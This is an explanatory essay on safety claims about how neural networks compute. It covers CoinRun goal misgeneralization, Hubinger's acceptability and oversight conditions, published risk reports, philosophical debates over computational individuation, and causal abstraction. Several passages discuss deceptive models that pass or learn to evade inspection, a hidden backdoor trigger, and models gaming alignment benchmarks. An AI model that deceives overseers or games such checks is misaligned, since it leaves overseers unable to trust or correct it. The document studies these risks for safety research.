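# Safety claims about how a neural network computes that do not attribute goals to it

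## Why state safety without mentioning goals

A mechanism-level safety claim gives a reason to expect safe behaviour from a trained neural network by describing how the network computes its outputs, without saying what it wants or believes. Two examples are "The network runs no internal search over distant outcomes" and "Nothing in this input can affect that output." Most discussion of AI risk is instead about goals, such as whether a system wants to help its users, please whoever grades it, or keep itself running. Goals are hard to detect in a network. More fundamentally, a network's goals may not be definite enough for claims about them to be true or false.

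### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. It takes in numbers that encode an image or a text, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this over many layers until it reaches an output, such as a probability for each possible move in a game. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better. The weights usually stay fixed after training.

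An activation is a number that a unit of the network produces while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input, so investigators read them to see what the network is doing at a given moment. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers prefer to study features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they analyze as a whole. A feature label is a researcher's description of a feature, such as "coin" or "end wall", and it can be wrong even when the feature has been measured exactly.

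A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen variable, such as whether a coin is on the screen, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher must intervene by changing an activation or a weight and observing the effect on the output.

### The agent that ran past the coin

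CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the weights towards actions that earn reward. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, the only reward available, and ended the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agent played well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent handled the obstacles as competently as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

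Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to move right and had not learned to seek the coin. But several descriptions of its goal fit the training record. "Wants the coin", "wants to go right", "wants to touch the wall" and "wants the episode to end" all predict the same successful runs. The tests with a moved coin count heavily against the first but leave others possible. Because the wall was still a candidate, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going every time, which rules out "wants to touch the wall". It does not rule out "wants to get as far as possible from the starting point", "wants to keep the scenery scrolling", or other descriptions that fit the same behavior.

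Even the evidence that the agent is indifferent to the coin is mixed. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would hit it by accident, and their agent missed the coin somewhat less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the extra 3.63 points may come from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. A weak tendency to move towards coins could also explain the difference, and the totals alone do not distinguish between the two explanations.

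The training method adds a further complication because it uses an "actor" to choose the moves and a "critic" to estimate future reward, which guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. They peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, but the actor ran on through it. The critic's estimates therefore suggest that the system's goal was to reach the wall, while the actor's behavior suggests that it was to move right.

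More varied training fixes the failure. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. This is good news for the engineer, but it doesn't settle what the agent is after. A reliable coin collector may be after coins, yellow discs, or whatever ends the level. Langosco and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

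A little probability theory shows why more data of the same kind does not help. Langosco and colleagues represent a candidate goal as a reward function R, start with a prior weight η(R) for each candidate, and update on an observed run τ. For two candidates this gives

η(R₁ | τ) / η(R₂ | τ) = [p(τ | R₁) / p(τ | R₂)] × [η(R₁) / η(R₂)].

If both goals make the observed run equally likely, the first bracket equals 1 and the odds stay at their prior value, no matter how many such runs we observe. The choice between the two goals then depends entirely on the prior, and Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

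New situations can break some of these ties. Whether they could ever break all of them is an old philosophical question, best known from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke considers someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. He defines a rival operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's answers so far fit both plus and quus, so what makes it true that the person meant plus? The answers the person would give if asked don't settle this. They are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to read, and they would include mistakes, which someone would still have to identify.

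The same problem arises for a network. Even with a complete table of what the CoinRun agent would do on every possible screen, we could not determine whether the agent, when it runs past the coin, is trying to reach the coin and failing or trying to go right and succeeding. Philosophers still dispute Kripke's sceptical conclusion. If it holds for networks, a sentence such as "this model does not want power" may have no definite truth value, however long anyone studies the model.

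### Attempts to define goal-directedness

One response is to define goals so that they can be measured. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines the existing attempts and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The main behavioural definition that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise comes from Matt MacDermott and colleagues. It treats a system as directed towards a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) to the extent that assuming the system optimises that function predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese scores high, while one that wanders at random scores low. But if the cheese is removed, every route is equally good, so wandering is optimal. The same is true if the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues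 excludes goals a system cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting the outcome depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

They regard puzzles of that sort as technical and fixable, but they worry more about granularity, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, cheese now or cheese later, the cheese or only its protein. They see no way to distinguish a goal described by n propositions from one that needs an additional proposition, except with exact definitions that would be useless outside toy examples. The problem gets harder with other agents. If two mice each react to the other's move, their decisions depend on each other in a circle, and the game-theoretic methods for resolving this scale exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

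Mechanistic definitions place goals inside the system, where researchers typically look for them with a probe. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks, or even different parts of one network, may pursue the same goal by different algorithms, so a probe has no single pattern to find. They also argue that a goal can depend on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow may still be looking for cheese. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but it did no better than chance.

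That experiment is weak support. It examines weights, whereas the probing work it is meant to challenge examines activations, and it stretches the word "goal" to cover separating one cloud of points from another. The granularity argument is stronger, but it also has limits. It can be indeterminate whether a mouse wants cheese or cheese protein, yet still clear that it does not want a bath. The claim "this model is not trying to seize control of its servers" may be coarse enough to be clear in the same way. Someone who defends goal talk on these grounds has to show that it is never indeterminate whether a network's goal is the harmless one or the dangerous one. It was indeterminate in CoinRun, where the goal the designers intended and the goal that led to failure fitted the training record equally well.

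Rajcic and Søgaard would accept goal measures as heuristics whose assumptions are stated openly. They also recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations.

### Behaviour, mechanism and content

Three kinds of claim are now in play, and the CoinRun agent can supply an invented example of each. "When the coin's position is random, the agent reaches the right end in at least 90% of levels" is a claim about behaviour. "Fixing the activations from which a probe can read the coin's position at their average values changes the probability of each move by less than one percentage point" is a claim about mechanism. "The agent wants to reach the right end" is a claim about content, meaning what a state is about or what a goal is a goal of. (Whether the mechanism-level claim secretly needs the label "coin's position" is a separate problem.)

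Even if claims about a network's content are doubtful, behavioural tests alone are not enough, because they only sample behaviour. The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* illustrates this with a simple model. It assumes that a system has the same unknown probability of behaving acceptably at every step, independently, and that every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable step in the next m is m/(n + m + 1), which is about one half if deployment is as long as training. The risk is small only when deployment is much shorter than training, and even then the calculation assumes that deployment looks just like training.

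Behavior in testing may not predict behavior in deployment if a system reacts to differences between the two. The essay borrows an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when the essay appeared. No tester could have produced this trigger, but it might still appear later. The weights that would respond to it are already present during testing, so a claim about mechanism can in principle cover inputs that no one can write down.

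Such a claim can be checked only if it specifies the system, the level of description, the range of inputs, and the tolerance. The system has to be named because, in CoinRun, a statement about the actor may be false of the critic, and for a deployed product the surrounding software may matter too. The level of description matters because a process that can't be seen in single activations may be clear in what passes between layers. The range of inputs could be the training levels, levels with the coin anywhere, or every possible arrangement of pixels. The tolerance is how large a departure the claim permits, and whether that limit applies on average or in the worst case. Departures of one percentage point per move can add up over a game of hundreds of moves, and an average can hide a large departure on a single frame.

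### Which properties are worth checking

An exact claim can still be useless for safety. Around 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, worked out what conditions a property of models must meet for checking it to rule out catastrophe. He started from Christiano's idea of "acceptable" behaviour. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns high reward on average is good enough for its makers, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable.

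Hubinger uses three yes-or-no predicates of a model M. S(M) means that M is safe, in the weak sense that it is not catastrophic. A(M) means that M has the acceptable property, whatever that turns out to be. O(M) means that the overseer judges M to have it, where the overseer might be engineers with interpretability tools or another AI system. Two conditions link them:

- For every M, if A(M) then S(M).
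- For every M, if S(M) and O(M) then A(M).

The basic acceptability condition, A implies S, requires every acceptable model to be safe. For a mechanism-level claim, this condition is the hard part to establish. If A is "runs no internal search", someone has to show that a network without internal search cannot cause the catastrophe in question, and measurements of the network cannot show this.

The basic oversight condition, S and O imply A, requires the overseer's approval to be correct whenever the model is safe. It deliberately requires nothing of the overseer when the model is catastrophic, because such a model might be very good at passing inspection. The two conditions together are therefore consistent with the overseer approving a model that is neither safe nor acceptable.

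Hubinger proposes to avoid this by keeping training from ever reaching such a model. Training must start from a safe model. The catastrophic models must be surrounded by a buffer of models that are still safe but lack the property or fail the inspection. The buffer must be too wide for a single training step to cross, and every step taken inside it must lead away from the catastrophic models. Training must also be able to reach a model that has the property, passes the inspection and does its job nearly as well as the best safe model would, and the checks must not make training much harder. A wider buffer gives more protection but also excludes more good models.

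Hubinger's reasons for not inspecting for deception itself are that a model that isn't deceptive now may become deceptive later, and that training an already deceptive model to satisfy a deception detector may make it better at hiding. The leading candidate for A at the time was myopia, which means selecting outputs without regard to effects beyond the current step or episode. Hubinger's views have shifted since, but the conditions do not depend on A being myopia. They also allow A to have content, and "non-deceptive" has been a candidate too.

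### What safety arguments rest on now

Published safety arguments rely mostly on claims that are not about how a model computes. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several are that various kinds of misalignment are improbable or would do little expected harm, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the details of the training actually used, and an alignment assessment. Others are that safeguards would probably limit the damage. These headline claims concern the models' capabilities, the safeguards around them and, as people usually understand "misalignment", the models' goals, and none describes how the models compute.

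The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had a right of veto but made no redactions. The review is better evidence about the structure of the argument than about the models.

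Any argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, such as the first of Anthropic's eight claims, weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

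Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more generally that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to game it. Cotra proposes producing and publishing far more concrete evidence before anyone talks of verification. A mechanism-level claim that specified its system, level, inputs and tolerance would meet the complaint about precision. But it would also presuppose that there is a fact about which computation a network performs, and a doubt much like Kripke's applies to that assumption too.

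## Whether a computation can be identified without saying what it means

Philosophers of computation usually raise the doubt with logic gates, which are small circuits that turn two inputs into one output and are much simpler than a neural network. They ask about the individuation of computation, or what determines which computation a physical system performs. On the semantic view, this depends partly on content, meaning what the system's states represent. Someone who holds a non-semantic view thinks content never makes a difference, but can still agree that most computers carry information about payrolls or the weather, and that people build them for that reason.

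Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, defends the semantic view and separates two claims within it, both of which he accepts. The first is that content helps to distinguish computers from things that do not compute, such as stomachs and hurricanes. The second is that content helps to determine whether two computers perform the same computation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because he thought the form of a computer's symbols was enough to classify its computations. Shagrir also describes a middle position, on which content matters for some computations, such as those of the visual system, but not for others.

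Shagrir's semantic view is about which physical processes count as the same computation, and it does not require meanings to have physical effects. A pocket calculator responds to the physical form of its 0s and 1s, and Shagrir agrees that it would run exactly as before if its users interpreted them differently or not at all.

### A gate that is both AND and OR

Which logical function a gate computes depends on which voltage stands for 1. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, it computes OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0.

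| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high is 1, the gate computes AND. If high is 0, the same gate computes OR. More measurement would not settle which one it computes, because both descriptions, each with its own labels, predict the same voltages for every input. Kripke's plus and quus, by comparison, give different answers to some sums. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016) reports that Mark Sprevak concluded from a gate of this kind that identifying a computation requires at least a minimal content, such as 5 volts representing 1.

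Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, work out how far the ambiguity extends. They start from a "grounding function", a list of a system's physical inputs and the corresponding physical outputs. This list is a scientific hypothesis about the system, so it can't be chosen arbitrarily. A labelling then replaces each physical quantity with a symbol, using the same symbol for that quantity throughout. If two labellings with the same symbols yield different functions, it is indeterminate which of those functions the system computes.

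For functions of 0s and 1s, swapping the labels turns a function f into its dual:

f*(x, y) = NOT f(NOT x, NOT y).

The dual of AND is OR. The dual of exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, is equivalence, which gives 1 when the inputs match. But negation is its own dual, so a circuit that turns high voltage into low and low into high computes negation whichever voltage means 1. Any circuit made entirely of parts whose functions are their own duals also computes the same function either way. The function a circuit computes therefore often, but not always, depends on which voltage means 1.

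Fresco, Copeland and Wolf think that ambiguity about which computation a structure performs adds a step to scientific explanation but does not need to be eliminated. A neuroscientist who finds a circuit that fits AND should look at further evidence, such as the properties of neighbouring circuits, before concluding that AND rather than OR explains the animal's behaviour. The three also speculate that the brain exploits the ambiguity by using a single structure for different computations in different tasks.

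### A gate with three levels

Shagrir designed a gate that is harder to dismiss as a matter of words than a swap of labels. It distinguishes low (0–3 V), medium (4–6 V) and high (7–10 V) voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
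| high | medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium | high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Counting only high as 1 yields AND, and counting medium and high as 1 yields OR. The difference comes from whether medium is grouped with low or with high, not from swapping labels, since high means 1 and low means 0 in both cases.

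Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers had conflated two phenomena. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) adopt the distinction in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, using "interpretative indeterminacy" for doubt about which value a state has and "abstract indeterminacy" for doubt about which physical states belong together. Gualtiero Piccinini, a leading defender of a non-semantic view, considers relabelling states harmless because it changes nothing about how the system works, but he accepts that grouping them is a real problem. Both kinds of indeterminacy can affect the same gate, since someone who has settled how to group its physical states can still swap the labels.

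The three-level gate computes a function under exactly two of the three ways to sort its levels into two classes. It computes none when high and low are in one class and medium is in the other. Two high inputs then give an output in the first class, but a high and a low input give an output in the second, even though all the inputs in both cases belong to the first class.

That restriction separates the example from an older and more extreme argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, roughly, almost every physical system implements every automaton. An automaton is an abstract machine defined by its states and the rules for moving between them. A system implements one when its physical states and the causal relations between them match those states and rules. Critics replied that Putnam and Searle had matched physical states to abstract ones arbitrarily, and that a genuine implementation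 has to respect causal structure and group physically similar states together. Shagrir's gate meets both requirements, and its classes are neighbouring ranges of a single quantity, which is how engineers ordinarily build 0s and 1s.

The ambiguity carries over to larger systems. Shagrir describes another three-level gate, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes exclusive or if only high counts as 1, and OR if medium counts too. If this gate runs in parallel with the original one and only high counts as 1, the pair adds two binary digits. The original gate supplies the carry and the new one supplies the units, so 1 + 1 gives 10. If medium also counts as 1, the same hardware is two OR gates and does not add.

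Two ways of grouping a gate's signal levels into 0s and 1s can give the same function but different logical states. A gate whose output always equals the lower of its two inputs computes AND whether medium is grouped with low as 0 or with high as 1. But when both inputs are medium, it is computing AND of two 0s under the first grouping and AND of two 1s under the second.

### The master argument

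Shagrir builds what he calls the master argument for the semantic view on gates like these. It runs as follows:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify the system by the computation it performs, we may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. So something besides implementation must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
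4. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

The gates show that one system can implement several automata. Shagrir then compares the ambiguous adder with a machine that implements the adder but not the pair of OR gates, to show that classification varies with context. If two people use these machines to add, we would surely say that the machines perform the same computation, even though one of them also implements something else. We would no longer say so if the owner of the ambiguous machine then used it for a task that depends on the OR gates. The new task changes which automaton we use to classify the machine's computation, although the hardware is the same.

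Shagrir argues that some further factor must determine which of the automata a system implements counts as its computation. One might object that a piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature while differing in many other ways, and nothing has to single out temperature for this to be true. Shagrir replies that a classification by temperature must group the two pieces together, whereas two machines that both implement the adder may still count as performing different computations. The system's internal physical properties can't determine which computation it performs either, because the same voltages implement both automata.

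The step from context to content relies on examples. Suppose a sensor contains the three-level gate, and its low and medium outputs carry the content "apple" while its high outputs carry "orange". Shagrir holds that the sensor then computes AND, because AND groups the outputs the same way their content does. If the sensor is moved to an environment where medium outputs also carry "orange", it computes OR. When inputs and outputs do not determine which of two automata a system implements, the content of its internal states may.

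Content matters here only in whether different levels have the same content. If low and medium both mean "green" and high means "red", changing the meanings to "apple" and "orange" leaves the computation as it was. The computation changes only if medium shares its content with high instead of low. This makes the view more plausible, since nobody thinks a calculator starts computing something new when its owner counts oranges instead of apples. But it also means that sameness and difference of content can't distinguish AND from OR in the two-level gate, because high and low differ in content whichever of them means 1. Choosing between AND and OR takes specific contents such as "zero" and "one". The master argument is therefore more convincing about which levels to group together than about which level to label 1.

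It also doesn't cover systems whose states lack content, because its examples all concern systems whose states already have it. To cover the rest, Shagrir relies on a separate argument that computing systems always have content. In an earlier article, *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir remarks that where internal states have no content at all, the system's computational identity is "truly" indeterminate.

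Many philosophers hope to explain content by means of computation, so they resist the conclusion that computing depends on representing. If a mind represents the world partly by computing, that conclusion makes their explanation circular. Shagrir replies that the circle is vicious only if nobody can explain the content of computational states in independent, non-mental terms. That is a fair answer, but it gives up one attraction of computational explanation, which seemed to need no prior theory of meaning.

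Of the non-semantic views, Shagrir comes closest to accepting Frances Egan's. As he describes it, Egan holds that what a structure's states represent about the world does not affect which computation it performs. On this view, the structure keeps the same mathematical content in every setting, which lets scientists generalise across environments. A circuit that computes an integral can do so in an eye or anywhere else. Shagrir agrees that changing the content of a fixed set of computational states does not change the computation. But he objects that the states are not fixed in advance, because in the three-level gate content determines which voltages form one state. To answer him, a defender of Egan's view has to say what fixes the grouping without mentioning content.

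### Looking for a more basic structure

Dewhurst answers that nobody has to choose a grouping. A computing mechanism consists of digits, which are discrete physical units, and processors, which turn strings of digits into further digits. The three-level gate has three types of digit, and its table of voltages is enough to identify its computation. Voltages also distinguish the two-level gate from its mirror image, a gate whose output is low only when both inputs are low, even though either could serve as an AND gate in a suitable system. Dewhurst concedes that it is indeterminate whether a gate is AND or OR until someone specifies its content, and he concludes that logic is not part of a physical system's computational identity.

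This removes the ambiguity but has a serious drawback. If one adder is built from three-level gates and another from two-level gates, Dewhurst has to say that they perform different computations, even though both add, because one has three types of digit and the other has two. He accepts this and suggests distinguishing sameness of algorithm from sameness of computation. He also acknowledges that, taken to its limit, the view might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, and says he is unsure how best to respond.

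Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, makes this point by comparing an electrical gate with a hydraulic one that behaves the same way but runs on water pressure instead of voltage. Most computer scientists would say that the two gates can compute the same function, but on Dewhurst's account they cannot. Dewhurst suggests counting only physical differences that the processors can detect. This may keep two slightly different electrical gates in the same class, but the electrical and hydraulic gates would still be in different ones.

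Dewhurst also suggests letting experts decide which physical properties matter, as cardiologists decide which features of a heart to compare. Shagrir replies that if a system has only one computational property, its full physical structure, the experts have nothing to select from, and the two adders remain different. If it has many, and the experts may pick the adder and ignore the rest, they are doing what the master argument says we do when we single out one automaton from several.

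Dimitri Coelho Mollo keeps the single basic structure but does not define it by voltage. He groups physical values together when the whole device responds to them in the same way. The three-level gate then has three classes of input and output, A, B and C, and any device with the same pattern of responses performs the same computation, whether it runs on electricity or water. In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, he requires a computing system to manipulate its parts according to a rule that depends only on how those parts can vary, not on what they are made of. Doing this must also be one of the system's functions, in the sense that pumping blood is a function of the heart.

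On this account, a three-level device and a two-level device still never perform the same computation. Coelho Mollo thinks this is correct because the three-level device can do more. Shagrir disagrees. He imagines a factory whose sensors all work by implementing the same automaton. If someone later discovered that a few of them also implement other automata, he thinks we would still regard all the sensors as computationally equivalent. The basic structure also changes easily. If a three-level gate turned out to respond differently to 0–1 volt and 1.5–3 volts, its basic structure would be different, and so would its computation. Analogue devices can respond to continuous variation, so every individual device could end up being its own type.

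Shagrir also appeals to scientific practice. Vision scientists explain how an animal detects edges by saying that its visual system computes a mathematical operation on light intensities, and they keep this explanation when they learn that the cells involved have more levels than the operation requires. Fresco worries that although we group 1.32 volts and 2.31 volts together because the device treats them alike, deciding that it does may depend on already having a function in mind.

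The dispute is partly about the word "computation". Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo have identified something determinate, a complete table of a system's responses, without appealing to content. But they cannot say that "it adds" or "it is an AND gate" is part of the system's computational identity, and scientists and engineers mostly use descriptions of that kind.

### Looking outside the system

Piccinini accepts that context selects among the automata but denies that the context has to involve content. He appeals instead to functions, in the sense of what a thing is for, and to the system's immediate surroundings, such as a computer's keyboard and display or an animal's sense receptors and muscle fibres. Suppose the three-level gate drives an arm that moves only when the output is high. The movement groups medium with low, so we can tell that the gate computes AND without saying what anything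 represents.

Shagrir replies by giving the arm three levels too, so that it stays still when the output is low, moves a little when it is medium, and moves a lot when it is high. Someone then has to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which raises the original problem again. Piccinini can say that systems normally perform their "maximal task", the one that uses all the distinctions they make, and that the gate therefore computes a three-valued function rather than AND or OR. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf doubt that this holds in general. The arithmetic unit of an ordinary processor has more inputs than any one of its operations needs, and in many settings it does not perform its maximal task.

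Shagrir has another case, in which medium and high outputs carry the content "orange" and low outputs carry the content "apple", but the arm moves only when the output is high. The computation is OR if we group the outputs by content and AND if we group them by whether the arm moves. Shagrir argues that OR explains how the system sorts apples from oranges. That seems right, but he also allows that AND might explain the movement. The case therefore supports a weaker conclusion than his, namely that the computation we identify depends on what we are trying to explain, and that content matters when the explanation is of something that involves content. Shagrir calls this part of his case tentative.

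Shagrir claims that content would determine the computation even if function and content always varied together. In that case, we could use the function to explain in non-semantic terms what the content is.

Other philosophers have tried to identify a computation partly by what it does for the organism in its environment, still without appealing to content. This strategy is called wide functional individuation. Fresco illustrates it with a brain circuit that two species of rodent might share. The circuit receives a hunger signal and a visual signal, and can trigger a search for food. Fresco supposes that a hopping mouse does best to forage only when it is hungry and sees something edible. A golden hamster, which stores food in its cheek pouches, does best to forage when either condition holds. The circuit then has the function of computing AND in the mouse and OR in the hamster.

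This example is weaker than it looks, because animals that forage on different occasions already differ in how they respond to the circuit, and Piccinini could use that difference without appealing to anything outside the animal's body. Fresco answers that the relevant input is the seed itself, not the light that reaches the eye.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf give a cleaner example, also invented. A species of plankton has two light receptors, each of which distinguishes darkness, dim light and bright light. The animal drifts if both receptors detect darkness, swims upwards if both detect bright light, and moves sideways otherwise, so it acts as a three-level gate. In one setting, its food lies near the surface and only upward movement reaches it, so the visual system computes AND. In another, the danger is competition from crowded neighbours and any active movement gets the animal away from them,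 so the system computes OR. The animal's body and responses are the same in both settings.

They recommend looking beyond a system only when its internal organisation does not settle which computation it performs, and then trying nearby functions before remote ones. They do not think that appealing to functions implicitly attributes representational content to the system. Hearts and wings have functions without representing anything, and most theories of representation also require something else, such as the ability to track the same object by different cues.

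The strategy has some strange consequences, which Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept. If half the plankton drift to another continent and thrive there without using the output of their visual system, that system no longer computes, although its structure has not changed. Functions of this kind also depend on history. Suppose two animals are physical duplicates, and each has a part that exploits OR. If the part evolved in one animal but arose by accident in the other, only the first animal's visual system has the function of computing OR.

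Shagrir had already set the test for any such account, which is to group outcomes in every case without mentioning content. He doubts that anyone has shown how to do this. If a large movement reaches apples and a medium movement does not, that seems to be a reason to choose AND, but the medium movement may turn out to reach small apples. Someone has to group the outcomes again at each step outwards. The plankton case does not fully answer him, because Fresco, Artiga and Wolf assume that there is a natural way to sort changes of position into drifting, sideways and upward movement, and they leave open what makes it natural. Natural selection may supply some of the boundaries, since an animal that stays too deep gets no food, but it is less clear that it can do so when benefits increase gradually with movement.

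### Whether the computation is a fact about the system

Everyone in this disagreement can accept the table of voltages. They can also accept that the three-level gate does not compute exclusive or, because no consistent grouping and labelling of its voltages gives that result. They disagree about what more there is to a statement such as "this gate computes AND".

On the semantic view, the statement can be objectively true, but its truth depends partly on content. Shagrir points out that if the content of brain states does not depend on any observer, then neither does the computation it helps determine. The content of a laptop's states comes at least partly from its designers and users. In either case, establishing that the gate computes AND requires first establishing something about what its states represent.

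Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo hold that there is a fact about which computation the gate performs that doesn't depend on interpretation, but that "AND" does not express it. The fact is that the gate turns certain voltages, or certain classes of input, into others. Coelho Mollo also requires that the gate be for computing, which depends on its design, its evolutionary history or its contribution to an organism's goals. Under wide functional individuation, "it computes AND" is a fact that requires no interpretation, provided that the relevant functions are determinate. But an investigator who examined only the gate could miss this fact, because it may depend on the gate's surroundings and past. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf hold that for many systems there is no fact about which of two functions they compute. It would still be true that the two-level gate computes AND or OR, though they think that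 scientists who stopped there would be giving up too early.

Computational perspectivalism holds that whether a system computes, and what it computes, depends partly on the explanatory perspective people take towards it. Coelho Mollo, who rejects this view, finds versions of it in Paul Schweizer's work and in a later article by Dewhurst. In Dewhurst's version, a mechanism has the function of computing only where ascribing that function helps to explain something. The physical structure still imposes limits, since people may posit only digits to which the system responds systematically, but almost every physical system would compute something.

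Coelho Mollo distinguishes thin perspectives from thick ones. A thin perspective requires little more than one person's interests, so someone could regard a lamp as computing the identity function merely to illustrate a point. A thick perspective includes the theories, methods and standards of a scientific community. From a thick perspective, a computational description must add to our knowledge, explain how the system reliably handles varied inputs, and let people predict the effects of interventions. A computational description of digestion would probably fail this test, because it adds little to what physiologists already know. From a thick perspective, scientists can also specify what a system is supposed to compute and so tell when it has gone wrong, whereas from a thin perspective anyone may call the same output correct or mistaken.

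Coelho Mollo nevertheless argues that every form of perspectivalism either reduces to a view that doesn't need perspectives or gives an implausible account of computation. If perspectivalism is right, the three-level gate computes AND for a scientist explaining the arm's movement and OR for one explaining how the system sorts fruit. Shagrir's own case of the apples and oranges suggests something close to this.

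## Whether a network has one correct mechanistic description

Several algorithms often pass the standard tests for identifying which algorithm a neural network runs, even though researchers can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the network as often as they like. This is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. How many algorithms pass depends on how freely researchers may translate between the network's activations and an algorithm's variables.

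### Swapping values between two runs

The usual test of whether an algorithm describes a network's computation is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose this as an account of what it takes to implement a computation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

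One of their examples is an algorithm with four binary inputs. It sets a variable B₁ to 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 otherwise, and sets B₂ the same way for the last two. It outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. They pair it with a 13-unit network in which two units jointly play the role of B₁, because the activations of those two units are equal exactly when the first two inputs match.

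To test this mapping, a researcher performs an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 0, 0, 0, 1. Only the first pair matches, so the output is 0.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 0, 1, 1, 1. Only the last pair matches, so the output is again 0.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the two units for B₁ with their values from the source run and let the network finish.
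4. Make the same change in the algorithm. B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 0, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1.

The network passes if its output also changes to 1. Neither input produces a 1 by itself, so a pass is some evidence that the two units carry the result of the first comparison. Repeating the test on many pairs of inputs yields a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction) / (all swaps tested).

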